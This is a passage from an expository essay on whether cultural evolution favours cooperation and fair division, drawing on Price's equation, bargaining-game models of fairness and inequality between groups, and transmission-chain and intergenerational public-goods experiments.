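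The obvious objection is that selfish people do better than cooperators inside every group, so cooperation should disappear before the groups have time to compete. The geneticist George Price developed an equation in the 1970s that helps to answer it. Richerson and colleagues (2003) adopt his approach, in which selection can act at any level where things differ and pass on their differences. For groups of equal size whose norms pass faithfully to learners, the equation is

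w̄ × Δp = Cov(W, P) + Average[Cov(w, q)]

Here w is the number of learners who take their norms from a given person, and w̄ is its average over the whole population. Δp is the change in the share of the population that holds the norm. W is the average of w within a group, and P is the share of that group's members who hold the norm. For each person, q is 1 if she holds the norm and 0 otherwise. The covariance Cov is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The first term on the right compares groups, and the second compares people within each group and then averages the results.

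In a hypothetical example, villages A and B each have ten people, with eight cooperators in A and two in B. Each person attracts two learners, plus half a learner for every cooperator in their village, because cooperation makes the whole village prosper. Each cooperator then loses one learner because cooperating takes effort.

| | Cooperators now | Learners per cooperator | Learners per shirker | Cooperators among the learners |
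|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 | 6 | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Village B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 | 3 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Cooperation falls in both villages but rises in the population as a whole, because the more cooperative village attracts far more learners. The equation gives the same result. People in A attract an average of 5.2 learners each and people in B attract 2.8, so the overall average, w̄, is 4. A's average is 1.2 above the overall average, and its share of cooperators is 0.3 above the overall share of 0.5. B is below both by the same amounts, so the between-group term is 1.2 × 0.3, or 0.36. Within each village, cooperators attract one learner fewer than shirkers, which gives a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 × −1, or −0.16. The two terms add up to 0.20, and dividing by w̄ gives a rise of 0.05, from 50 to 55 per cent.

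The gain would not last, because A's descendants would come to make up nearly the whole population while cooperation kept falling among them. This is why most defenders of cultural group selection now rely on norms that punishment has already made stable. Suppose that village A punishes its shirkers, so that each attracts four learners instead of six, and leave aside any disadvantage to the punishers. Cooperators in A now do better than shirkers, so selection within the village favours cooperation too, and nobody there has to sacrifice her own interests for the village to win. The share of cooperators rises from 80 to 83 per cent within A, and from 50 to 58 per cent overall.

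Migration raises another difficulty because it removes the differences between groups. If people move between the two villages until each has five cooperators, the between-group term falls to zero. Without punishment, cooperation then drops from 50 to 44 per cent in one generation. Biologists doubt group selection on genes largely for this reason, since a migrant takes her genes with her and has children with the locals. Norms are different because a newcomer can learn the local ones, as the Hadza do when they change camps, and she has good reason to if the locals punish violations. *Transmission coupling mechanisms* argues that selection among several stable states therefore escapes the usual criticisms of group selection, but that this kind of selection is unlikely to be important in genetic evolution.

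Some critics accept the arithmetic but see no need to talk about groups. They can find the 44 cooperators among 80 learners by adding up individuals, without calculating a between-group term. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that a new level of selection complicates the theory for no good reason. Henrich replies that sexual selection is also just a part of natural selection, and that biologists learned a great deal by studying it separately. This part of the dispute is about whether to treat selection between groups separately, which doesn't change how many people cooperate.

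Cultural group selection might eventually change intuitions as well as rules, since Henrich and Boyd, like Chudek and Henrich, think that living under cooperative norms favours genes for cooperation. This genetic change would take far longer than the spread of the rules.

### How fast groups replace one another

In 1995, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups went extinct. Turchin gives their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples in the study, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. Most members of a defeated clan usually survived and went to live with relatives in other clans, so a clan could disappear without most of its people dying.

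At the median of these rates, about half of all clans would disappear within a century. A norm spreads much more slowly than clans disappear, since a clan may lose a war for reasons unrelated to the norm. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimate that a norm needs at least 500 years, or twenty generations, to spread through conflict between groups. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, human societies grew from fairly small communities to vast states over the last 12,000 years. That is long enough for about two dozen norms to spread this way one after another, though several could spread at once. Conflict between groups might help explain very long trends, but it is too slow to explain a norm that changes within a lifetime.

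Turchin thinks that even these figures exaggerate how much selection occurred. The clans that fought one another mostly belonged to the same ethnic and linguistic group, and the island's more than 1,000 languages are evidence that larger groups seldom disappeared. If neighbouring clans hold nearly the same norms, the between-group term in Price's equation is close to zero however often clans disappear. Turchin contrasts New Guinea's mountains and forests with the Eurasian steppe, where one language after another spread over thousands of kilometres and displaced its predecessors. On his account, competition between groups can strongly affect which norms survive in places like the steppe, but has very little effect in the New Guinea highlands.

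Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) surveyed 60 cultures and found wide agreement about what counts as good, including helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and being brave. This is surprising if competition sorts norms so slowly and groups settle on their norms largely by accident, because norms should then vary greatly and many should be harmful. Perhaps groups with worse norms disappeared long ago, or perhaps people never picked their norms at random. Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, trace moral intuitions to several evolved systems, each suited to a different kind of social interaction. For example, hunters whose success depends mainly on luck gain from sharing widely, so people should find it natural to share in such conditions. Ideas that fit these systems spread more easily. Under either explanation, norms that nearly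 all societies hold may be very old, and their survival is better evidence of persistence than of accumulation.

### Deliberate rules and power

People can also improve their norms on purpose. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey were overfishing their waters. They spent about a decade trying different arrangements and settled on a system of fishing rights that benefits everyone and makes cheating easy to detect and punish. Ostrom, who recorded the case, found no rival village driving the change, which took a fraction of the 500 years that conflict between groups would need. Deliberate change also makes accumulation easier to understand, because people who know why a rule exists can repair it when it fails. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe institutions as packages of norms that fit together, which leaders sometimes clarify and write down. Later generations can then amend one clause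 of a written rule and keep the rest.

Deliberate improvement of norms depends on who makes the rules. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that the standard models of moral evolution wrongly assume that people choose which norms to copy. A ruler can impose a practice on a whole population by decree, and then people's preferences about whom to imitate hardly matter. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, Cofnas argues that since at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, hundreds of thousands of years ago, majority coalitions have controlled human bands and used force to impose norms deliberately shaped to promote the common good.

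The punishment inequality can account for some of this if we drop its assumption that all punishers are equally strong. A landlord who can deprive a household of six days' work by cutting off its water has a p of 6, and can enforce a two-day duty alone. He could just as easily make the household spend those two days on his own fields. Which norms last then depends on who can hurt whom, and Cofnas likewise holds that the balance of power among factions largely decides which norms prevail in a society. He adds that norms that frustrate many people's evolved impulses are less stable because they provoke resistance. This protects only people who can resist, and the rest get whatever they can win by bargaining.

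Some groups with ruinous rulers probably lose out to better-run groups, but cultural group selection works against bad treatment only where that treatment weakens the group. A landlord who forces his tenants to dig a longer canal may make the valley richer and stronger than its neighbours, and his rule would then spread because of its success. Boehm's majority coalitions are more hopeful, since a rule that most of the band supports must at least suit most of the band. But the majority has much less reason to consider people outside it, so its rules could become steadily fairer to its members without becoming any fairer to strangers.

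## Does cultural evolution favour fair division?

Some theorists try to explain fairness without appealing to punishment or competition between groups. They use evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread through a population, to study whether people who copy successful strategies will end up dividing things equally. In their models, equal division arises easily when everyone is alike, but lasting unfairness between groups also arises easily once people can tell two groups apart.

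### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms starts *Evolution of the Social Contract* with two people dividing a chocolate cake to which they have equal claim. Each writes down the share she wants without seeing the other's demand. If the two demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each person gets what she asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Most people would ask for half, and when Nydegger and Owen ran an experiment in which participants divided a dollar, all of them split it evenly.

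Self-interest alone doesn't explain why people split a cake evenly. If you expect the other person to demand two thirds, you do best by demanding one third, and she does best by demanding two thirds if she expects that. Neither of you can gain by changing your demand alone, which makes the pair of demands a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of every pair of positive demands that uses up the cake, so an even split is only one of infinitely many equilibria.

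Skyrms makes more progress by asking which demand a whole population could settle on. If everyone demands 60 per cent, everyone gets nothing, and a newcomer who asks for 35 per cent does better. If everyone demands 30 per cent, a newcomer who asks for slightly more does better. Half is the only shared demand that no newcomer can improve on, apart from an unstable case in which everyone demands the whole cake.

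### How a strategy spreads

A population might also settle on a mixture of demands. To find out, theorists use the replicator dynamics, a rule under which strategies that earn more than average spread and those that earn less shrink:

new share = old share × (strategy's average payoff ÷ population's average payoff)

Biologists introduced the rule to describe reproduction, but it also describes people who imitate strategies in proportion to their success.

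Suppose people can demand only 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of the cake, and call these strategies modest, fair and greedy. Let m and g be the shares of the population that are modest and greedy. If people meet at random, the average payoffs are:

- Modest: 1/3, because a demand for 1/3 is compatible with every other demand.
- Fair: 1/2 × (1 − g), because a fair person gets her half unless she meets a greedy one.
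- Greedy: 2/3 × m, because a greedy person gets paid only when she meets a modest one.

If the population starts with equal numbers of each, the modest and the fair earn 1/3 and the greedy earn 2/9. The greedy therefore shrink from 33 to 25 per cent of the population, and the other two grow to 37.5 per cent each. With fewer greedy people, the fair now earn 3/8, more than anyone else. After one more round they make up 43 per cent of the population, and eventually they take over.

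A population in which everyone is fair is stable. A half mixed with modest and greedy people in equal numbers is stable too, as the payoffs to a single newcomer show:

| Newcomer's demand | Payoff if everyone else demands 1/2 | Payoff if half demand 1/3 and half demand 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

In the mixed population, modest and greedy people both average 1/3, while a newcomer who demands half gets it only when she meets a modest person, and so averages 1/4. The mixture is also stable. If the greedy rise to 60 per cent of the population, they average only 0.27 and their share shrinks, and if they fall to 40 per cent, they average 0.4 and their share grows. This population wastes a third of its cake, because two greedy people get nothing when they meet and two modest people leave some uneaten. Everyone would be better off if they all demanded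 half, but the first person to switch would get less than before.

### How often fairness wins

Where a population ends up depends on where it starts. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) ran a finer version of the game, with ten dimes to divide, from 100,000 random starting populations. About 62 per cent ended with everyone demanding five dimes. Another 27 per cent ended in a mixture of people demanding four and people demanding six, and most of the rest in a mixture of three and seven. With larger or smaller units of money, between 57 and 63 per cent reached fair division. These figures depend on treating every starting mixture as equally likely, which may not be true of any real society.

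Occasional experiments by individuals also favour fairness, but slowly. Peyton Young, an economist, proved that if people try random demands, but rarely enough, the population will spend nearly all its time at fair division in the very long run. Alexander and Skyrms doubt that this explains much. In a population of 10,000 stuck in the mixture of four and six, 1,334 of the people demanding six would have to try five at once.

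Fairness does much better if people tend to meet others who use the same strategy. Skyrms represents this tendency by a number e, which raises the chance of meeting someone with the same strategy from x to x + e × (1 − x), where x is that strategy's share of the population. When e = 0.2, greedy people meet one another more often, so their share of the mixture falls to three eighths, where they again earn 1/3. A rare fair newcomer meets another fair person 20% of the time and a modest person 50% of the time, so she averages 1/2 × 0.7, or 0.35. This is more than 1/3, so fairness spreads. At this value of e, every population that starts with some of each strategy ends up entirely fair.

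Bargaining with neighbours has a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 simulated people on a square grid. Each bargained with the eight people around her, then copied the most successful of them if that person had done better than she had. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of trials, after about sixteen rounds on average. When they replaced the neighbours with eight new strangers each round, the figure dropped to about 68 per cent.

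The reason can be seen at the edge of a cluster of fair people. Someone just inside the edge deals only with other fair people and collects 40 dimes. A person just outside it who demands six dimes gets nothing from her three fair neighbours and at most 30 dimes from the other five. Fair people at the edge therefore copy the fair people behind them, and the cluster grows.

These results are better evidence that fairness spreads and persists than that it accumulates. Once everyone demands half, a later generation has nothing to add. The simulated populations also reach that point from random starting points within a few dozen rounds, without inheriting a partly built norm.

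### Why should like meet like?

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, object that Skyrms gives too little reason to expect people to meet others like themselves. Children who grow up together may learn the same norm and then deal with one another, which would produce some clustering. But if people choose their partners, only fair players have a reason to seek out their own kind, because modest players get the share they ask for whomever they meet and greedy players do best by avoiding each other.

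In simulations by D'Arms and his co-authors, some starting populations again ended up as a mixture of modest and greedy when only the fair sought each other out. The number of starting populations that did so rose by about 67 per cent when the greedy also avoided one another. It rose by roughly another 13 per cent when searching for partners reduced the payoff of those who were choosy.

Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, replies that he meant his claim modestly, as only "the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice. He also shows that his result with clustering survives small enough changes to the equations. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since having greedy people avoid each other is a large change. The grid model is a better answer, because nobody in it chooses partners and clusters form as people copy their neighbours.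 It fits a village of farmers with fixed plots better than a city where a hard bargainer can keep looking for someone who will give in.

There is also a gap between the game and the moral sense it is supposed to explain. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, doubt that our ancestors often made simultaneous demands and lost everything if they asked for too much. They point out that many people reject equal shares when one person needs the cake more or did more to make it. Someone who demands half may have no view about justice, and may just assume that the other person will think as she does. So the models explain at most why people split things evenly when nothing distinguishes them, and do less to explain why they would feel that an uneven split is wrong.

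### Two groups

Usually something does distinguish them. Young, Epstein and Axtell (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, showed that expectations about who gets what can arise from random events and then sustain themselves for long periods, even though nothing justifies them. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor developed the idea in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) and surveys later models in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022).

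Suppose everyone is visibly green or yellow, the colours mean nothing in themselves, and people can make one demand of their own group and another of the other group. Suppose too that yellows have come to demand 2/3 from greens, and greens 1/3 from yellows. A green who demands half from a yellow gets nothing instead of 1/3, because 1/2 and 2/3 add up to more than the whole cake. A yellow who demands half from a green gets half instead of 2/3. Neither side gains by switching to the fair demand, so the convention is stable.

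It is also efficient, unlike the unfair mixture within a single population, where people couldn't tell whom to give way to and so wasted a third of the cake. Here people can tell by colour and waste none, so equal division loses the advantage it had within one population, where it was the only way for everybody to avoid waste. Greens can still divide everything equally with greens, and yellows with yellows, so a yellow child could grow up with a strong and well-practised sense of fairness and still take two thirds from every green she meets.

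Such a convention can begin by accident. In Young and his colleagues' model, people remember how past partners behaved and choose the demand that would have earned them the most. Suppose a green remembers that four of her last ten yellow partners demanded 2/3 and the other six demanded half. Demanding half would have earned her an average of 0.30, while demanding 1/3 would have earned 0.33, so she asks for 1/3 from now on. Once enough greens do this, yellows remember greens asking for little and earn more by demanding 2/3.

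How often this happens depends on the model. O'Connor reports that in this one the two groups reached fair terms more often than unfair ones, though unfair terms kept appearing. She finds that unfairness is highly likely under many other reasonable conditions. Her models require only that people recognise social categories, treat others differently according to category, and learn to do what benefits them.

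### Why weaker and smaller groups get less

So far the two groups have been equally strong. In most bargaining models, a side's power depends on what it has left if the bargain fails. Suppose a yellow can fall back on savings worth a quarter of a cake, while a green has nothing. Suppose also that each side faces opponents who demand either 1/2 or 2/3. A green does better to give in and ask for 1/3 once more than a third of yellows demand 2/3. A yellow does better to give in only once more than two thirds of greens demand 2/3. Greens will therefore tend to back down first. In an evolutionary model by Bruner and O'Connor, the stronger group usually came to make the high demand, though chance sometimes reversed the result.

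A few powerful members can be enough to benefit a whole group. LaCroix and O'Connor modelled populations in which only some members of one group had power. People who had dealt with those members applied what they had learned to the rest of the group, who gained as well. For example, if a few husbands use violence to get their way at home, women may learn to expect less from men in general.

Unfair advantages can also accumulate. In one of O'Connor's models, a group that bargains well has more to fall back on the next time, which helps it bargain well again. In this model, one group always ends up with a lasting advantage. This process is closer to a ratchet than anything in the models of fair division.

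Small groups tend to do worse even when they are just as strong. If greens make up a tenth of the population and people meet at random, nine in ten of a green's partners are yellow, but only one in ten of a yellow's partners is green. Greens therefore learn how to deal with yellows much faster. They often learn to make the safe, low demand, and yellows then slowly learn to take advantage of it. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) found that risk aversion strengthens this effect. Learning faster may instead help a minority if high demands happen to succeed early on, because the minority quickly learns to demand a lot. But getting nothing is a more serious risk for poorer groups, so the effect will usually widen existing gaps. As some evidence from outside simulations, O'Connor cites an experiment by Mohseni and colleagues in which smaller groups tended to end up with less.

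All these models leave out conquest, slavery and theft, as O'Connor acknowledges. They show how unfair terms can arise and last even when everyone bargains freely, so they probably understate how much unfairness to expect in history.

### Changing an unfair convention

A green who refuses to accept a third loses out if she refuses alone, but if more than a quarter of greens demand half, yellows do better by asking for half too. If 30 per cent of greens demand half, for example, a yellow who keeps demanding 2/3 gets it from only the other 70 per cent and averages 0.47. Until yellows adjust, though, the greens who hold out get nothing from those who demand 2/3. O'Connor thinks this may be why social change so often takes protest and organised resistance. A yellow who comes to feel that the convention is unjust changes nothing unless she also asks for less, and O'Connor doubts that moral education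 or training against bias can do much alone.

Weakening the boundary between groups would also make fair division more likely. Popa and colleagues found that unfair conventions cannot last if people are free to switch groups, because anyone who gets a third will join the group that gets two thirds. They also found that unfairness is less likely to evolve when people often mistake members of one group for members of the other. In the same models, a powerful group has reason to maintain the boundary. O'Connor gives the historical example of sumptuary laws, which barred oppressed racial groups from dressing like the privileged. She expects unfairness to keep returning after reforms because people will go on noticing categories and learning what benefits them.

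## What happens to norms passed down in experiments?

In most models of cultural evolution, people copy the most successful behavior or the most common one. Laboratory experiments can test what people actually do with a rule or story handed down to them, and researchers have mostly used two designs. In a transmission chain, which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett developed in 1932, one participant reads a text and writes down what she remembers or would teach. The next participant reads only that version, and so on, so researchers can see which ideas survive retelling and how they change. In an intergenerational game, a group plays for money and then leaves advice for the group that replaces it. These games test whether people act on what they inherit when they would earn more by ignoring it.

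### How advice becomes a prohibition

Partington and colleagues used chains to study how a community might acquire a rule that nobody set. They wrote five short stories about an island with two kinds of creature, blue Hibbles and yellow Glerks. Each story warned of one danger to Glerks. Purple berries poison them, purple rivers freeze their blood, the branches of purple trees break easily, snakes live in purple bushes, and tigers live in purple caves. None of the stories mentioned a rule or a penalty.

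For each story, the researchers recruited 90 American adults per generation. People in the first generation read the story, imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child about the island. They then rated on a six-point scale how much they agreed with several statements, including that the action was forbidden and that Glerks were punished for it. Each person in each later generation read one randomly chosen answer from the previous generation instead of the story, then did the same tasks. The chains ran for four generations. As a baseline, a separate group read the original stories and gave ratings without writing anything.

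Average agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 in the baseline group to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average answer to the first question moved from undecided to mild agreement. The change was modest, but the pattern was similar for all five stories, and nobody had proposed a rule.

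The change came from how people taught and how they interpreted what they heard. A parent might tell her child not to eat the purple berries because they are poisonous. Some parents leave out the reason, and their children can't pass it on. Over the generations, reasons dropped out and only bare instructions remained. Participants who heard a bare instruction had to guess whether it was advice or law, and many guessed that it was law.

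Partington and colleagues then tried variations, using one story for each. When the story said only that Glerks find purple berries icky, participants still came to see eating them as forbidden. They also came to believe the berries were dangerous, with agreement rising from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth. People given an instruction without a reason rated the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than people given an instruction with a reason.

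In another variation, the berries poisoned Hibbles, but the story gave Glerks no reason to avoid eating the berries themselves. Glerk parents could have taught their children a considerate rule, not to give the berries to Hibbles. By the fourth generation, only 3 per cent of answers were a bare instruction of that kind, while 44 per cent simply told Glerks not to eat the berries, a pointless taboo that left out the danger to Hibbles.

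Prohibitions lasted once they existed. When the story began by saying that Glerks are not allowed to eat the berries, agreement that this was forbidden was still 4.93 in the fourth generation, although by then some participants had invented a danger to explain the rule. Prohibitions also grew when participants imagined teaching a newcomer to the island instead of a child, though agreement that the action was allowed did not clearly fall in that case.

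This process could turn many kinds of advice into rules, kind or unkind. Partington and colleagues suggest that some norms of cooperation may have begun as warnings that people who cheat lose their partners, and that later generations learned only that cheating is wrong. Similarly, a warning that people across the river carry disease could become a rule against contact with them. The researchers did not test rules that ask people to help others. The rules that did emerge protected Glerks no better than the original warnings, and the people who held them knew less about the reasons behind them. Partington and colleagues point out that people may abandon a norm more easily once they have forgotten its purpose, even if it still serves one.

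### Which stories survive retelling

People often learn norms from stories, and they remember some kinds of content better than others, a tendency known as content bias. If stories of kindness survived retelling better than stories of cruelty, a culture might gradually accumulate good examples. Two experiments, both with chains of four people, seem to have conflicting results on whether kind stories survive better.

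Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, used ten short stories, each in two versions with the same outcome. In one story, Nigel has to walk two miles home in the rain because his bicycle has a flat tyre. A thorn punctured the tyre in one version, and somebody slashed it in the other. Participants in ten chains typed out each story from memory, and the researchers counted how many of the original details survived. Versions with a moral element did no better overall than versions without one. But the higher other people had rated a story for moral goodness, the better it survived, while ratings for moral badness made no difference. Morally good content again had an advantage in a second experiment, which also measured the electrical activity of participants' skin, a sign of emotional arousal. People passed on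 the more arousing stories less accurately.

Some evidence from the first experiment points the other way, because stories of anger and disgust survived better than stories of gratitude or elevation, the uplifting feeling people get from seeing a good deed. The advantage of moral goodness appeared in a statistical model that controlled for each story's main emotion. The experiment used only ten pairs of stories, so it is hard to separate the effect of moral goodness from whatever else made some of them memorable.

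In *The sky is falling* (2017), Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues passed one story down 92 chains of people. The story contained clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and people increasingly turned the ambiguous events into bad ones as they retold the story. Videos meant to raise or lower participants' anxiety did not change this.

These results are compatible because the two experiments compared different things. Stubbersfield's team tested whether wrongdoing makes a mishap more memorable, since Nigel has a miserable walk whether a thorn or a vandal is responsible. Bebbington's team compared unpleasant events with pleasant ones, and an event can be unpleasant without anyone having done wrong. Stubbersfield's participants also received a prompt for each story, whereas Bebbington's had to fit good and bad events into a single retelling.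 In Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of Bebbington's paper, Piers Kelly adds that fiction needs problems to be interesting. He wonders what participants would have done if they had thought the story was true.

Both experiments tested what people remember, but in ordinary life people also choose what to repeat. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, reviews research on attention, memory and sharing, and finds that people can favour different content in each. In one study he describes, people favoured negative content only when they had no listener, perhaps because they wanted to make a good impression. In *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (2018), van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues found that participants more often chose to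 pass on positive, calm stories. According to Stubbersfield, those participants preferred to share negative stories only with friends.

Messages about risk often become more negative as people pass them on. Neuroscience News' *Bad News Becomes Hysteria in Crowds* describes an experiment in which people passed on initially balanced information. The messages gained negative statements, especially on the more frightening topic, and showing people the original information again did not correct this.

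These findings give little support to the asymmetry claim. The advantage of morally good content is small and depends on the task, and bad news often does better. But people can remember cruelty without approving of it. A village may repeat the story of a treacherous guest for centuries because it teaches children what guests must never do. To find out whether harmful norms spread more easily than kind ones, researchers would have to measure what listeners conclude they ought to do, as Partington and colleagues did, as well as what they remember.

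### Advice from one group of players to the next

Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, tested whether people pass down cooperation when each person would earn more by being selfish. In each of ten rounds, five players received ten tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubled the pot and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of a token for each one she put in. Five new players then took over. Players also received half of what their successor earned, which gave them a reason to leave useful advice.

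The researchers ran four sets of lineages at colleges in the United States, India and New Zealand. In some lineages, each player received a private note from the person she replaced. In others, everyone received a sheet with the advice of all five predecessors. In a third group, the experimenter also read the sheet aloud. The table shows what share of their tokens players contributed on average.

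| How the advice arrived | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private note | 47.6% | 57.5% | 55% |
| Shared sheet | 37.6% | 31% | 15.4% |
| Shared sheet, read aloud | 63% | 75% | 70% |

Groups with no advice contributed 50.4 per cent on average, so inheriting advice helped only when everyone heard it together. About half of the players gave roughly what they expected others to give, and hearing the advice together probably reassured them that the rest would cooperate.

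The advice also changed. In the lineages that heard it aloud, the average recommended first contribution rose from 8.4 tokens to 8.8 and then 9.3. In the lineages that read it silently, the recommendation fell from 7 tokens to 3 and then recovered slightly to 3.4, and nearly 40 per cent of players advised giving nothing. To separate the effect of reading the advice aloud from that of the changing advice, the researchers gave identical advice to eight further groups and read it aloud to four of them. Those four contributed 64.5 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for the others. This 13-point gap is about half the gap between the two kinds of lineage, which suggests that much of the rest came from the inherited advice.

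A fairly small difference in how people received advice thus grew in both directions as each generation responded to the one before. In the lineages where advice sheets were not read aloud, the share of zero contributions rose from 28 to 66 per cent over three generations, a steadier trend than the rise and partial fall among those who heard the advice aloud. Selfish advice can therefore build on earlier selfish advice, at least for three generations in a small number of lineages.

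Generous advice also spread further than generous behaviour. Players in the read-aloud lineages gave an average of only 4.6 tokens in their last round, when their giving could no longer affect later rounds, and then recommended about nine to their successors. This may have been hypocrisy, but the advice was also sensible, since a successor would earn more if the whole group gave generously. Someone who studied only the written advice would overestimate how generous these groups were.

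In *Breeding Cooperation* (2015), Hillis and Lubell also found that cooperative advice led the next generation to contribute more and to talk more cooperatively. Groups that could also communicate during the game cooperated most. But the experimenters influenced which advice survived. A 2010 conference paper on the work, also titled *Breeding Cooperation*, describes "selectively exposing" later players to cooperative messages. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would select cooperative advice themselves.

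### Punishing generous people

Players in Chaudhuri's experiment could not punish one another. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that people in some places punish those who contribute a lot as well as those who contribute too little. Many models of punishment assume that people punish only low contributors.

Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Riyadh and Chengdu. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each player received 20 tokens per round. In one version, players could then anonymously spend a token to take three tokens away from anyone in the group. They call this antisocial punishment when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

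Antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who contributed as much as they did or more, occurred in every city. It was rarest in Boston and most severe in Muscat, and in some cities it was as harsh as the punishment of people who had contributed less. Punishment of low contributors varied much less between cities. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

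The option to punish had very different effects across cities. In Melbourne, average contributions were 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it, while in Athens they were 6.4 and 5.7. Punishment raised cooperation in eleven cities, though only weakly in some, and had no clear effect in the other five. In earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, punishment had always raised cooperation in games like this.

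Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of high contributors. Players did not know who had punished them, but those who had contributed most were the most likely suspects, and players who had just lost tokens to punishment punished high contributors more. Some may also have resented generous players for making them look bad, or punished anyone who departed from what most people did. This antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These are correlations between countries, and the experiment did not follow norms from one generation to the next, so it can't show that students had inherited a norm against generosity.

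Even so, it shows that a society can't improve its norms just by giving people more power to punish. If a newcomer to one of these groups gives generously and loses tokens for it, she learns to give less. Antisocial punishment could then keep a group stingy for generations, whether it comes from revenge or an inherited norm. The figures also include punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher, so they overstate how often people punished others for being more generous.

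### Improvement over several generations

None of these experiments shows people improving a prosocial norm, keeping the improvement and then improving it again. The prohibitions about purple berries became stronger without becoming more useful. Chaudhuri's read-aloud groups gained 12 percentage points in one generation and lost five in the next. Their advice became more generous twice in a row, but was soon close to the maximum of ten tokens.

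Experiments on practical tasks have found clearer improvement. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) describes one in which groups had 12 minutes to work on a jigsaw puzzle after seeing what earlier groups had done. Performance improved over four generations when groups could see three earlier attempts. In another, groups of four solved anagrams and chose between red cards, which paid each player 10 cents, and blue cards, which paid 25 cents but then made the group wait. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, and the others immediately told the newcomer how to choose. Later generations settled on the card that paid better, which was blue when the wait was one minute and red when it was three.

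Baum and Richerson tested whether groups could develop a policy of punishing free riders. Ten students at a time played ten rounds, and in each round they could each put up to 50 cents into a fund that the experimenters doubled and shared equally. A player who gave nothing while everyone else gave 50 cents earned 40 cents more than they would have by giving 50 cents too. Each person who chose to punish fined such players 10 cents, so it took four punishers to remove the gain. Players wrote messages every round, and the experimenter read them aloud. In the first experiment each group left advice for the next, and in the second some players returned as "elders".

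When punishing was free, groups punished a lot from early on. When it cost two or five cents, no lasting policy of punishment clearly developed. At one cent, punishment in all four lineages first became rare or disappeared, then grew over several generations. In the three lineages that ran long enough to level off, the average number of punishers settled between 4.25 and 5. The fourth had reached four punishers, the number needed to make free-riding pointless, when the experiment ended early. Different people did the punishing in different rounds and generations, so Baum and Richerson treat the policy as belonging to the group.

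Inherited advice had a limited effect on punishment. One lineage began with nine out of ten advisers recommending punishment, but punishment still fell to zero by the ninth generation before it recovered. A single elder who urged punishment had no effect on newcomers, but when two urged it, newcomers' rate of punishment rose from 14 to 38 per cent.

These four lineages come closest to repeated improvement in a cooperative norm. Like the homing pigeons, though, they eventually had little left to improve. Contributions in the one-cent groups of the second experiment were high from the start, so cooperation had little room to grow. Students less willing to cooperate at the outset might have left more room for improvement, but Baum and Richerson think antisocial punishment could slow progress in places where it is common.

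The lineages also did not compete, so cultural group selection could not operate. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2016), the groups that earned least had to stop playing, and cooperation increased. Players may have cooperated more because they wanted to stay in the game, so this result alone doesn't show that better norms outlasted worse ones.

Baum and Richerson also had no comparison group like the pigeons that flew alone. They say they don't know what would have happened if one group of ten had played for 15 sessions instead of handing over to new players. That group might have reached the same policy just as quickly, which would mean the players didn't need earlier generations to learn the game.

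## Have cooperation and fairness grown over history?

The lineages in these experiments lasted hours or days, while any growth of fairness in human societies has probably taken centuries. Researchers can't run economic games with people who lived centuries ago, so they rely on less direct evidence. They compare living societies, pool decades of similar experiments and surveys, and search historical records for what people believed.

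### Games in living societies

The best-known comparisons use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a second, anonymous player. If the second player accepts, both get their shares, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish second player would accept any amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

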